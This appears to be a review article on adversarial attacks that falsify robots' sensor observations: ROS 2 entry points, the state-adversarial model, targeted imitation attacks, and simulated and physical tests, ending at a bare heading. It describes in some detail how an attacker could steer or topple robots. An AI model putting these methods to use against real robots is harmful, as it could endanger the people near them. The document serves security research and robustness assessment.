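# Targeted attacks on robots through their sensor data: when the threat is realistic

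## How sensor readings become a robot's state, and where an attacker could change them

A mobile robot computes its position from sensors that count the turns of its wheels, register its rotation and measure the distance to nearby walls. Many times a second, software combines these readings into one position, and a controller uses that position to choose the next movement. An attacker who can falsify the readings may therefore be able to influence where the robot goes without sending it a command. Security researchers have tried this on cars, drones and ground robots. Machine-learning researchers study a more abstract version, mostly in simulation, in which the attacker rewrites the numbers that a trained controller receives.

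The *state* is the true physical situation of the robot and its surroundings, such as positions, speeds and joint angles. The *observation* is what the controller receives about the state, as numbers or images, and it may be wrong. The *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that turns each observation into an action. A *state perturbation* is a deliberate change to the observation that leaves the true state as it is. Some papers call this an observation attack, which is a better name. Engineers also use "state" loosely for the software's estimate of the state, which can cause confusion because falsifying the estimate does not by itself move the robot.

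### One position, from the wheels to the motors

On a small two-wheeled robot, encoders measure how far each wheel has turned, and a chip called an inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures the body's rotation and acceleration. The readings then travel over wires. *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019) traces their path on the TurtleBot 3, an educational robot. A circuit board reads the IMU and drives the wheels, and a USB cable connects that board to the main computer.

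On the computer, the reading becomes a message. The middleware, an open-source framework called ROS 2, carries messages between the robot's programs (nodes) over named channels (topics), using a lower-level protocol called DDS. One node publishes wheel data to a topic, and every node subscribed to that topic receives it.

The wheel data still has to become a position. Nav2's *Setting Up Odometry*, a guide to navigation software for ROS 2, gives the arithmetic for wheel speeds v_L and v_R and wheels a distance d apart:

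forward speed = (v_R + v_L) / 2

turning rate = (v_R − v_L) / d

The robot adds these up over time to compute its position, a method called odometry. Because the position is a running sum, an error stays in it. The wheels of the guide's example robot are 40 cm apart. If the right wheel's speed reads 1 cm/s too high, the computed turning rate is off by 0.025 radians per second, and after ten seconds the computed heading is off by about 14 degrees.

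Such errors can occur without an attacker. Encoders drift with distance and IMUs drift with time, so robots usually combine the two in a state estimator, commonly a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next position from a model of the robot's motion, then corrects the prediction with each new reading, giving more weight to readings with less expected noise. In Nav2's *Smoothing Odometry using Robot Localization*, the filter merges wheel and IMU data and publishes a single estimate 30 times a second. A map can correct the remaining drift. The policy uses the estimate to output a speed and a turning rate, the circuit board drives the motors accordingly, and the encoders count the resulting wheel motion.

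Merging sensors also protects the robot, up to a point. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against autonomous vehicles and argue that a false reading matters only if it survives fusion and the later stages of the software. Many of the attacks they analyze work only under certain conditions, such as when satellite positioning or the IMU dominates the merged estimate. Such dominance can arise unintentionally. In Nav2's example, the filter takes the turning rate from both the wheels and the IMU, so a second sensor can contradict a false rate, but it takes the speed from the wheels alone, which leaves a false speed unchecked by any other sensor.

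Some newer robots have no state estimator on part of the path from sensors to actions. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. It takes the images more or less directly, so the image itself is the observation.

### Points of entry

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the parts of a robot into four layers: physical interaction, middleware, decision-making, and cloud services. It notes that failures rarely stay in the layer where they start. A position reading passes through the first three layers, and an attacker could falsify it at several points.

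| Point on the path | What the attacker changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings and sensor | The physical signal | Being nearby |
| Wiring | The raw reading on its way to the computer | Touching the hardware |
| Middleware | The message that carries the reading | Being on the robot's network, or running code on the robot |
| State estimator | The merged position, or the filter's settings | Running code on the robot; sometimes the network is enough |
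| Policy input | The observation itself | Running code on the robot |
| Motor commands | The action (no longer a state perturbation) | Often the same as for the middleware |

An attacker who is merely nearby can change a sensor's reading with sound, light, radio waves or magnetic fields, which researchers call signal injection. The attacker can also alter the scene the sensor observes, using a printed patch or a projector. Spoofing means feeding the sensor a false but believable signal, while jamming means overpowering the true one. Physics limits the range and precision of these attacks.

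*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) describes an attacker who tampers with the wiring by inserting a device between a sensor and the computer. This requires sustained physical access but no password or software privileges. The paper cites a demonstration on a camera connection that bypassed software integrity checks by changing the images before any software handled them.

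Access to the middleware depends heavily on how the owner set up the robot. ROS 1, the predecessor of ROS 2, relied on an isolated network as its main defense, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026). ROS 2 offers authentication, encryption and access control, but its documentation lists them as off by default. Even when they are on, a misconfigured program will by default still start, but without the protection. With security off, any node can publish to any topic. The attack model in *RIPA* (2026) covers a hijacked program already on the robot, a malicious component installed alongside the others, and an outsider with network access. *RIPA* also treats the unprotected setup as the usual one in practice, a claim that can be checked by auditing robots on sale.

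Authentication does not stop every attacker. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) describes one who already runs code alongside the robot's own programs and alters messages before the middleware protects them, so the altered messages appear genuine when they arrive.

Such code can come in through an update server, a stolen login or a third-party component. As an example of the last, Moulard and colleagues describe a robot that follows an object, using an outside supplier's program to estimate where the object is. Whoever controls that program can steer the robot by reporting that the object is to the left or right, and can make the robot accelerate into its user by reporting that the object is far away. The same document rates how exploitable each threat is, from 1 to 3. Replacing a sensor or tampering with its data bus gets a 1, and altering messages or writing to a channel without permission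 gets a 3. These ratings are engineers' judgments, not measurements, in a draft last revised in January 2021, but they suggest that a robot is easier to attack through an open network than through its sensor hardware.

### The standard model

Most experiments on learned policies skip the question of entry and start with the attacker already in place. Their usual model comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that learns from rewards. At each step the world is in a state s, the policy π picks an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). In the *state-adversarial* Markov decision process, an attacker adds a perturbation δ before the policy receives anything:

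observation: ŝ = s + δ, where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i

action: a drawn from π(a | ŝ)

next state: s′ drawn from p(s′ | s, a)

The last line contains the true s and not ŝ. Telling the software that a wall is further away does not move the wall.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any one number in the observation. For simulated walking robots, Zhang and colleagues apply it to normalized states, whose coordinates have been rescaled. Converting their ε of 0.075 for a one-legged hopper into the distances or angles a physical attacker would have to achieve therefore requires the scaling factor of every coordinate. For video games, where the observation is a screen image, their ε is 1/255, a single step of brightness per pixel. The budget also limits each coordinate separately, so the attacker may shift all of them at every step, each in its worst direction,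 even if the resulting position and speed could not occur together on a real robot.

Ordinary sensor noise follows fixed probabilities, whereas an attacker chooses δ to do the most harm, and the difference can be drastic. In a three-state toy example, Zhang and colleagues show that the policy that is best without an attacker receives no reward once an attacker misreports each state. A policy that acts at random still receives some reward because it ignores its observations.

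Part of the motivation for the model was worst-case measurement error, with no intruder involved. The example given is a car that hits a wall because its GPS position is off. A designer can therefore use the model to find out how badly a policy might behave if its input were wrong by up to ε, but it doesn't explain how anyone would produce δ.

### Aim, knowledge and write access

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) uses the example of a self-driving car to distinguish untargeted from targeted attacks. An untargeted attack tries to make the car crash anywhere along its route. A targeted attack might make it slow down or stop at a particular crossing to block traffic in a district the attacker has chosen.

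An untargeted attacker tries to minimize the victim's reward. A targeted attacker must first specify the behavior it wants as a target policy, then choose perturbations to the victim's observations that make the victim act as the target policy would in the true state. Defenses that aim to keep the reward high do not necessarily stop a targeted attack, because the behavior the attacker wants, such as a car dawdling at a crossing, may lose little reward. In a less demanding version of the attack, the attacker specifies only where the victim should end up, not the path it takes.

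Papers then sort attackers by what they know about the policy. A white-box attacker knows the policy's internals, including the network's parameters. A black-box attacker sees only the policy's inputs and outputs, and a no-box attacker sees only the inputs. Papers use these terms loosely, though. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies "black-box" both to an attacker who can query the network and to one who has the original training environment, which is substantial access.

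None of these labels covers the power to change data. Yamabe and colleagues list that power as a separate assumption and note that most attacks on reinforcement learning share it. Its full form is *write access*, the ability to replace the data the policy receives with chosen values. An attacker can have knowledge of the policy without write access, or write access without knowledge. A student who downloads the published weights of an open-source policy has white-box knowledge but no access to any robot that runs it. An intruder on a warehouse network may be able to publish position messages without knowing whether a neural network or a short script will read them. Someone who points a loudspeaker at an IMU can disturb the reading but may not be able to set it to a chosen value, which is less than write access. A "no-box" attack can therefore sound modest even when it requires control over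 the policy's input at every step.

### Twenty centimeters to the right

For a simple controller, write access with no knowledge of the policy can be enough. Suppose a robot should follow the center line of a corridor, and its policy corrects half of the observed offset at each step:

sideways movement = −0.5 × observed offset

Offsets to the left of the line are positive. The robot starts on the line, and an attacker adds 20 cm to every observed offset. The policy receives an offset of +20 cm and moves the robot 10 cm to the right. The true offset is now −10 cm and the observed offset is +10 cm, so the policy moves the robot another 5 cm to the right.

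| Step | True offset (cm) | Observed offset (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | −10 | 10 |
| 2 | −15 | 5 |
| 3 | −17.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | −18.75 | 1.25 |

After k steps the true offset is −20 × (1 − 0.5ᵏ) cm. The robot settles on a path parallel to the center line and 20 cm to the right of it, where its observed offset is zero. If the robot has 18 cm of clearance on that side, it touches the wall on the fourth step.

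The attacker did not need to know the factor 0.5, because any factor between 0 and 1 eventually leads to the same path. However, the false offset had to stay steady and get past the estimator. If the software averaged this source equally with one that had not been tampered with, the same 20 cm offset would displace the robot by only 10 cm.

*Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents* (Medici, LaValle and Sakçak, 2025) works out a fuller case with the same kind of proportional rule. The robot computes its position from the signal strengths of three towers. An attacker varies those signals to bring the robot to a destination the attacker has chosen, while the robot's own estimate shows it arriving at its original goal. The analysis assumes that the attacker knows the true situation completely and that the robot has no protection against spoofing.

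An attacker who can change a real robot's sensor data might also be able to control its motors directly. On an unprotected TurtleBot 3, the topic that carries speed commands is as open as the topics that carry sensor data, and Moulard and colleagues warn that someone could abuse it to damage the robot or hurt its users. Evidence that attacks through sensor data are a realistic threat therefore has to show that attackers can change the data on a robot in actual use, that they can make the robot do what they chose rather than merely fail, and that they would choose this route even when they may be able to drive the motors directly.

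## Experiments in which the attacker can rewrite the robot's observations

Many studies assume that the attacker can already rewrite observations, and measure how much control this gives over a trained policy. The earliest attacks targeted policies that played video games. Huang and colleagues (2017) used a policy's gradients, which describe how strongly each input number affects the output, to compute slight changes to the screen images of Atari games, and the policy's scores dropped sharply. Lin and colleagues (2017) perturbed the images only at the moments that mattered most, and also used an "enchanting" attack to lure the agent toward a state chosen in advance. CopyCAT (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2020) made the victim imitate an entire policy of the attacker's choosing. SA-RL (2021) introduced a second policy, the adversary, which learns by trial and error which false observations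 lower the victim's reward most. It needs no access to the victim's internals. PA-AD (2022) splits the adversary's job between a learned "director", which picks the direction to push the victim's behavior, and an optimizer, which calculates the false observation that pushes it there. The optimizer needs white-box access, meaning access to the victim's internals.

Planning ahead helps even an attacker who only wants to do harm. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small grid world in which the routes to the best and worst outcomes pass through the same square and both leave it to the right. An attacker who always pushes the agent away from its best action stops it from going right there, which also keeps it from reaching the worst outcome. A better attacker first works out a route to the worst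 outcome, then falsifies observations so that the agent follows it.

An attack's effect also depends on which numbers the attacker changes. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on a simulated four-wheeled robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. When the attacker spread the perturbation evenly over the whole observation, the robot wobbled but still reached the goal. When the attacker concentrated the same perturbation budget on the readings from the front, the robot ran into hazards and missed the goal.

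A targeted attack needs a description of the behavior the attacker wants, which can be hard to write down. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the description with comparisons. A person looks at two short clips of behavior and picks the one closer to what the attacker wants, and a reward model learns to predict these choices. If the model gives one clip a total reward of 2 and the other a total of 1, it predicts a preference for the first with probability e²/(e² + e), or 73%. An "intention policy" learns to collect this reward, and the adversary then learns to produce false observations that make the victim act like the intention policy. Training the adversary this way requires backpropagating through the victim's network, so RAT needs white-box access.

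Bai and colleagues tested RAT in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In eight tasks the attacker wanted the victim to do the opposite of what it had learned. RAT succeeded in 77.5% to 99% of episodes, while random noise succeeded in at most 5.5%. The labels meant to come from a person came from a script, which supplied between 1,000 and 7,000 per task and never made a mistake. In a looser demonstration, RAT made a simulated cheetah run backwards and a simulated two-legged walker balance on one foot.

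### The Behavior Imitation Attack

Yamabe and colleagues removed the need for access to the victim's internals by treating the victim as part of the attacker's environment. Suppose the victim has learned to open a window and the attacker wants the window closed. The attacker first records the desired behavior. In the main tests, the researchers recorded 20 episodes of a separate policy that they had fully trained to close the window.

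Next comes the adversary, a policy that turns the true state s into a false one, ŝ, within the budget. The victim acts on ŝ, and the adversary receives the new true state s′. For the adversary, the victim is just part of the machinery between ŝ and s′:

probability of s′ after s and ŝ = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a)

The sum runs over the actions a that the victim might take. The adversary doesn't need to know π or p separately. It chooses ŝ and observes s′, just as an ordinary learning robot chooses a motor command and observes the result, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train it without gradients from the victim.

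The adversary gets its reward from imitation learning. In the basic version, a further network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from the attacked victim rather than the recordings, and the adversary receives a reward of −log D for that step. The reward is about 0.1 when D is 0.9 and 2.3 when D is 0.1. The two networks train in alternation, and the victim's movements gradually become more like the recordings. Yamabe and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of imitation methods, the adversary that collects the most reward also brings the victim's behavior closest to the target policy.

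In the black-box version, the discriminator evaluates states together with the victim's actions. In the no-box version, it evaluates pairs of successive states, so the attacker never needs to observe an action. This change makes little difference in Meta-World, where the arm moves deterministically and two successive states largely reveal the action between them. Training took about six hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip. After that, the attacker can generate each false observation with a single pass through the adversary's network.

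### Closing a window and opening one

The main tests used five pairs of opposite tasks and a budget of ε = 0.3, so the attacker could shift each number in the observation by up to 0.3 times the standard deviation it had during the victim's training. The scores below are rewards for the attacker's task, averaged over 50 episodes. The last column gives the share of episodes in which the victim completed that task under the no-box attack.

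| Attacker's task | Policy trained for it | No-box attack | Random noise | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,543 | 4,036 | 947 | 74% |
| Open window | 4,508 | 557 | 322 | 6% |
| Close drawer | 4,868 | 4,626 | 1,069 | 100% |
| Open drawer | 4,713 | 1,445 | 841 | 0% |
| Close faucet | 4,754 | 3,041 | 897 | 60% |
| Open faucet | 4,544 | 2,718 | 1,372 | 8% |
| Press handle | 4,546 | 4,627 | 1,865 | 100% |
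| Pull handle | 4,442 | 4,193 | 1,426 | 100% |
| Lock door | 3,845 | 1,906 | 589 | 42% |
| Unlock door | 4,690 | 3,123 | 391 | 62% |

The scores somewhat overstate the attack's success because a victim can earn reward for moving in the right direction without finishing the task. The attack on the drawer scored 1,445 but never opened it.

The attacker could get the window closed but not open because it can only select from the actions that the victim would take in response to some observation within the budget, not insert its own. If no such observation makes a window-closing policy produce the movements that open a window, the attack fails. Yamabe and colleagues give essentially this explanation when they say that the victim's usual behavior and the target behavior are further apart on the hard tasks.

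Their other results support this explanation. Attacks with more knowledge did no better at opening the window: all five non-random attacks, including two with white-box access, scored between 493 and 566. A less ambitious target didn't help much either, as the attack reached only 585 when the recordings came from a half-trained policy that scored 2,076. But when the task was closing the window, the attack came close to whatever it imitated, scoring 777 against one demonstrator's 803 and 3,298 against another's 3,389. The explanation came after the results, though, and an attacker would probably have to train an adversary to find out which kind of task they face with a given victim.

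Knowledge of the victim's internals mattered less than planning. One white-box attack, used for comparison, had access to the target policy but calculated the best false observation separately at each step, and it scored only 1,666 on the window-closing task. Four recorded episodes worked about as well as 20, although a single one did worse. The attack budget had a large effect. With a small budget, some episodes on the easier tasks succeeded completely and others failed completely, which suggests that much depends on the arm's starting position.

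An attack of this kind can raise the victim's reward. In a second set of tests, Yamabe and colleagues used simulated walking robots that earn more reward the faster they move, and deliberately trained them only to a moderate pace. The attacker then tried to make them go faster. The black-box attack raised a one-legged hopper's reward from 1,405 to 3,198, which an operator who monitored only the reward would have taken for an improvement.

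The attack is much weaker when the observation is an image. In a small maze, the black-box version raised the victim's reward from 0.44 to 0.94, out of a possible 0.96, when the observation consisted of coordinates. With color images and a budget of three brightness steps per pixel, it raised the reward only from 0.37 to 0.48. The adversary has to output a value for every number in the observation, and an image contains thousands, so trial and error becomes very slow. Qiaoben and colleagues had noted the same problem for earlier learned adversaries on Atari screens. PA-AD reached 0.92 on the maze images, but it calculates its perturbations from the victim's internals.

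### Preparing an attack from recordings

A "no-box" attacker can still have dealings with the victim before the attack, despite the name. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows this by comparing what different attacks require. It counts any run of the victim's network as a query, whether the attacker is training or searching for a perturbation. A critic is a network trained alongside the policy to predict future reward or future rule violations.

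| Attack | Victim's gradients | Victim's critics | Queries to victim | Written safety rules | Recordings | Practice environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gradient-based | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Critic-based | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Guided by formal safety rules | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Substitute model built from queries | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
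| Behavior Imitation Attack | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Training the Behavior Imitation Attack requires the victim to respond to false observations throughout, because the adversary learns from those responses. The attacker may never read the victim's actions, but would still need either a copy of the victim to practice on or a way to practice on the real robot without anyone noticing.

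Fan and colleagues wanted to do without this. They attack "safe" reinforcement learning controllers, which learn to collect reward while keeping the number of rule violations below a limit. The attacker starts with 20 recorded episodes of a controller doing its job safely and a practice environment for the same task, but doesn't know the safety rules.

The attacker trains its own policy in the practice environment. A scoring network learns to tell this policy's states from the recorded ones, giving values near +1 to the policy's states and near −1 to the recorded ones. The attacker reasons that a state is probably against the rules if it earns high reward but the careful controller avoids it. The attacker then trains the policy further to avoid high-scoring states, so that it behaves more like the careful controller and can stand in for the victim. Using only the recordings, the attacker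 also fits a model that predicts the next observation from the current one and an action.

At each control step the attacker looks for the perturbation δ, within the budget, that maximizes

score( prediction( o, stand-in( o + δ ) ) )

The stand-in receives the falsified observation o + δ and picks an action. The prediction model calculates where that action would lead from the true observation o, and the scoring network rates how forbidden the result looks. After 25 small adjustments to δ, the attacker passes o + δ to the victim. The victim may not react as the stand-in did, so the method relies on two policies for the same task making similar mistakes.

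Fan and colleagues tested their attack in simulation on five tasks, with three budgets each. In 12 of the 15 combinations, the attack caused more violations than every form of random noise they tried. In the other three, all at small or medium budgets, noise caused more. At the largest budgets, the attack raised a car's violations from almost none to 257 per episode of at most 300 steps, and a drone's from none to 256.

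The reward did not always reflect the added violations. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the victim's average reward was 256.5 without an attack and between 246.7 and 255.8 with one, while the number of steps above the speed limit rose from 0.01 to 11.9 per episode. That is still few for an episode of up to 1,001 steps. The drone is a less clear example because its reward also fell, from 1,137 to between 829 and 964, as violations became far more frequent. The total number of violations can also be misleading. On another drone task, larger attack budgets made violations more frequent but ended so many flights early that the total per flight fell.

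When Fan and colleagues used recordings of a different controller for the same task, the attack caused about as many violations as it did with the victim's own recordings, with a median ratio of 1.03 over 33 comparisons. Keeping one robot's operating logs secret would therefore offer limited protection if someone else has published logs for the same task. They did not test whether the attack transfers to another task or to a robot that moves differently, and the attacker always had a practice environment that matched the victim's.

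### A small car on an indoor track

Fan and colleagues then tried the attack on a real robot, a small wheeled car called the ROSMASTER R2, driving on an indoor track. A computer on the car handled the sensors and the chassis, and a separate workstation ran the policy and the attack. A neural network compressed each camera image into 128 numbers, to which the software added the measured speed and turning rate. The policy received this list instead of the image, and the attack changed numbers in the list by up to ε = 0.1 each.

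The attack drove the car off the track in 17 of 19 segments, typically after 93 of 300 steps. The car stayed on the track in all 5 segments with random noise of the same size and in all 20 with no attack. Five segments is a small sample, but a further test gave a similar result. With twice the budget and access to the victim's gradients, the attack drove the car off the track in 9 of 9 segments, and random noise again did so in none. The car evidently tolerated random errors of this size, but not errors chosen by an attacker.

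Two older attack methods, restricted to the same information, drove the car off course in 4 of 10 and 6 of 15 segments. They try to change the victim's action as much as possible in any direction, whereas the newer attack aims for states that look forbidden. Given the victim's gradients, the newer attack and one of the older methods each succeeded in 5 of 5 segments. Aiming for particular states thus seems to matter most when the attacker has to guess how the victim will respond.

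Fan and colleagues also report a "cost" of 65% per segment under attack, against 9% without. This figure adds less information than it seems to, because once the car leaves the track, every remaining step in the segment counts as a violation. A segment that ends at step 93 gets a cost of 69% from the missing steps alone.

The result is among the strongest in this literature because a physical robot failed under an attack that the researchers had prepared without access to the victim's internals. However, they altered encoded data inside the software and did not try to spoof the camera. A change to the 128 numbers may not correspond to any image the camera could record, so the test does not show that a patch of light or a printed sign could have had the same effect. An intruder on the workstation might also have been able to set the throttle and steering directly.

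The attacker also did not choose where the car went. The attacker aimed to cause safety violations of any kind, which in this experiment meant making the car leave the track. In the terms used for the window and the drawer, this was an untargeted attack with a well-chosen measure of harm.

### Legs, landmarks and lidar

Researchers have also injected false data into the software of other real robots. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked ANYmal, a four-legged robot, while it ran a walking controller that had been used successfully in an underground robotics competition. A learned adversary falsified the robot's estimated body orientation by up to 3°, its commanded walking speed within half a meter per second in each direction, and its commanded turning rate. The researchers limited how quickly the false values could change so that they would resemble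 real errors. The attack toppled the robot on flat ground in simulation and in reality, although an early stop protected the real hardware. When the researchers scaled the orientation errors down to 2°, the robot stayed upright in both.

With the same limits, an adversary that could falsify only the observations of the body's orientation failed to topple the robot, and so did one that could falsify only the commands. The attack needed both, which weakens it as evidence about sensor data, because an attacker who can write walking commands can already steer the robot. Falsifying the orientation as well adds the ability to make it fall.

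Shi and colleagues were mainly interested in reliability. Motion-capture measurements showed that the robot's estimate of its own orientation was off by up to almost 3° on an ordinary indoor floor. Errors as large as the attack needed therefore occur naturally, though rarely in the damaging sequence. Such sequences are hard to find by hand. The researchers gave 100 volunteers with a robotics background five minutes each to topple a simulated robot with a simpler controller, by pushing it and overriding some of its commands, and only three succeeded. A learned adversary with comparable powers toppled it in 1.4 seconds on average.

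*Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (Li and Shang, 2026) targets an earlier stage, the software that computes the robot's position. Some robots locate themselves by comparing the current camera image with stored images of known locations. To save memory and time, the software compresses each image into a short code built from a fixed list of typical patterns. The attacker, who knows the neural network and the list, alters the pixels slightly so that parts of the code change to different patterns and the software retrieves the wrong location. Li and Shang tested this on a ground robot and a drone, injecting the altered pixels in software, and report a substantial loss of accuracy. Their method pushes the image away from its correct matches without selecting a particular wrong one, so it can get a robot lost, but leading the robot to a chosen place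 would take a further step.

The nearest counterpart for robots that navigate by lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, tests sensor failure rather than attack. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (2024) adds random errors of up to 5 m to the lidar readings inside marked zones and turns the camera image black in others. Policies that cope with this can tolerate meaningless sensor readings. If the results from the indoor track also hold for these robots, an attacker who chose the errors could have a greater effect with much smaller ones.

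### Models that act on camera images

Large models that turn images directly into actions give the attacker a bigger observation to alter. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) studies world-action models, which are related to vision-language-action models but also learn to predict how the scene will develop. The attacker intercepts the camera image in software, sends the model trial images, observes the resulting actions, and then replaces the real image with the one that changed the actions most. The paper does not claim that a physical object could produce the same effect.

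The perturbation was about 8 of 255 brightness steps per pixel, and the attacker tried 16 altered images each time the model made a new plan. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, one model's success rate fell from 96.5% to 43.1%. The success rates of two others fell from 98.1% to 61.5% and from 98.4% to 66.1%. The attack had less effect on a second set of tasks, RoboTwin, where the three models still succeeded 75% to 86% of the time.

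Random noise of the same size, which requires no attacker, caused much of the same damage. It lowered the success of the two models that started above 98% to 71.0% and 75.2%, nearly three quarters of the drop that BadWAM caused on them. Li and colleagues describe random noise as much weaker than their attack, but the comparison mainly suggests that these models are fragile. The small car, by contrast, drove normally under random noise.

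A variant of BadWAM is designed to change the robot's actions without changing the model's prediction of the future. Some designers hope to use that prediction as a safety check, stopping the robot when the predicted future looks wrong. The variant was almost as damaging as the original, with success rates of 63.0% and 67.0% on the two models that expose their predictions. However, it reduced the disturbance of the predicted future by only about 7%, from 14.0 to 13.0 on the researchers' scale, so its effect on the safety check is less clear than its effect on the task.

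BadWAM avoids the weakness of learned adversaries on images by running a new search for every plan. Each search took between about 3 and 31 seconds, depending on the number of trial images. A simulator can be paused for that long, but a real scene would change before the search finished. The researchers note that their prototype also spent time collecting statistics, so a faster version seems possible. They did not try the attack on a physical robot because they feared collisions and injuries.

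BadWAM is also untargeted. In Yamabe and colleagues' maze tests, steering an image-driven policy toward a chosen behavior worked well only with white-box access. Large camera-driven models look easy to disrupt, but there is much less evidence that an attacker without such access could make them do something specific.

### Success, given access

In all of these attacks, the researchers' own code delivered the false data. The results therefore estimate only one part of the risk:

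chance of a successful attack = chance of gaining access × chance of success given access

On the indoor track, the second factor was 17 in 19, or 89%, for one car and one policy. Testing more segments would not help estimate the first factor, and if that is close to zero for a given robot, so is the product. Researchers sometimes overlook this. In the slides for their conference talk, Yamabe and colleagues write that intervening on the observation "amounts to attacking an autonomous vehicle's LiDAR or cameras". They only replaced numbers in a simulator, so their experiments don't test that claim.

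These attacks need read access as well as write access. The adversary in the window task must read the true state at every step before the victim acts, and the attacker on the indoor track had a continuous feed of the true observation. An intruder who can write to a sensor channel but not read it, or who can alter only one of several sensors, has less access than these attacks assume.

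## Which assumptions of those experiments a real attacker could meet

In most of these simulations, "write access" combines four advantages. The attacker reads the true state at every control step, can change every number in the observation at once, finishes before the policy acts, and faces no second source of data that contradicts the false numbers. A simulator provides all four automatically because the experimenter's code sits between the simulated world and the policy. On a real robot, the attacker would have to obtain each one separately, and the difficulty depends on where the numbers in the observation come from.

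### Where 39 numbers would come from

The window and drawer tasks that Yamabe and colleagues attacked come from Meta-World, a benchmark whose observations always contain 39 numbers. According to the documentation of EnvPool, a library for running simulated environments, 18 of them describe the current moment, 18 describe the previous step, and 3 give the position of the goal. Meta-World's own documentation, the Farama Foundation's *State Space*, lists the 18 current values. On a real arm, those values would have to come from the following sources.

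| Entries | Count | Source on a real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Hand position and gripper opening | 4 | Encoders in the joints and gripper |
| First object's position and orientation | 7 | A vision system |
| Second object's position and orientation | 7 | A vision system, or nothing if the task has only one object |
| All of the above, one step earlier | 18 | The computer's memory |
| Goal position | 3 | The task description |

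The encoders measure joint angles, and software calculates the hand's position from those angles and the arm's dimensions. No sensor measures the goal, and some versions of the benchmark withhold it from the agent. *Meta-World+* (2025), a revision of the benchmark, explains that the three goal entries are zero in meta-learning, where the agent has to work out the task for itself.

In a task with one object, only 11 of the 39 numbers are fresh sensor readings. An attacker who deceives the camera from outside can influence seven of them. One step later, the false values also appear among the previous-step entries, but the attacker can't set those entries separately because the computer fills them from memory. To change all 39 numbers independently, the attacker would need to run code on the computer that assembles the observation or control a message that carries the finished list.

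Many real robots don't have exact object positions. *PLEX* (2023), which describes a method for training robot policies on camera images, calls these positions "privileged information" and doesn't give them to its policy. LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, offers a version of Meta-World in which the policy receives a camera image and four numbers for the hand and gripper. This setup is closer to a real arm and would probably be harder to attack this way, since Yamabe and colleagues' method had little effect when the observation was an image.

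### Reading, timing and cross-checks

An intruder on the robot's computer can read whatever the robot reads. Those measurements contain errors, unlike the exact state that a simulator provides, but they may be good enough. An attacker outside the robot would need their own camera, and software that tracks the arm and the object in time with the robot's control steps. An attacker who has taken over only the robot's camera knows where the object is and can perhaps estimate where the hand is, but doesn't receive the joint angles.

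Timing is probably the easiest requirement for a prepared attacker to meet. The Behavior Imitation Attack needs one pass through a trained neural network per step. Methods that search for a new perturbation at each step are slower. Yamabe and colleagues report that one of these took 37 seconds per episode on a data-center chip. That is about 74 milliseconds per step if the episode lasts the benchmark's full 500 steps, but a robot that acts 20 times a second leaves only 50 milliseconds per step. An attacker working over a communication network also has to fit transmission in both directions into that time.

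The simulated arm has no state estimator, no anomaly detector and no other program that uses the same data. A real arm has at least its motor controllers, which rely on the joint encoders to carry out each movement. If an attacker falsifies an encoder reading at the wiring, the motor controller also acts on it, and the arm may move before the policy has done anything. This violates the standard model's assumption that false data affects only the policy. The attacker can avoid affecting the controller by changing only the policy's copy of the data, but that again requires access to the software. Objects the arm handles also make false data easier to check, because while the gripper holds a cup, hand and cup have to move together, so a false position for one requires a matching false position for the other.

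### Three centimeters

To convert the budget of ε = 0.3 into centimeters, one has to undo the rescaling by each number's standard deviation. Suppose the hand's position along one axis had a standard deviation of 10 cm (an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy). Then

largest false shift = 0.3 × 10 cm = 3 cm

This is a small error by the benchmark's standards. *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* (2026) reports that Meta-World counts a task as done within 5 cm of the goal for pushing an object and within 7 cm for picking and placing one.

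The attacker can shift the reported hand position by up to 3 cm on all three axes at once, which moves it by up to √3 × 3 cm, or 5.2 cm. If the object's position has the same spread, the attacker can also shift its reported position the opposite way. The reported offset between hand and object is then wrong by up to 10.4 cm, a large error for a gripper that has to close around a handle.

The budget has no physical meaning for some entries, such as a placeholder that is always zero. Its standard deviation is zero, so a budget of 0.3 standard deviations should allow no change. But depending on how the code avoids dividing by zero, the attacker may still be able to add 0.3 to the rescaled number. The policy would then receive a value that never occurred in training, through an input that no sensor feeds.

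### Motions the arm cannot have made

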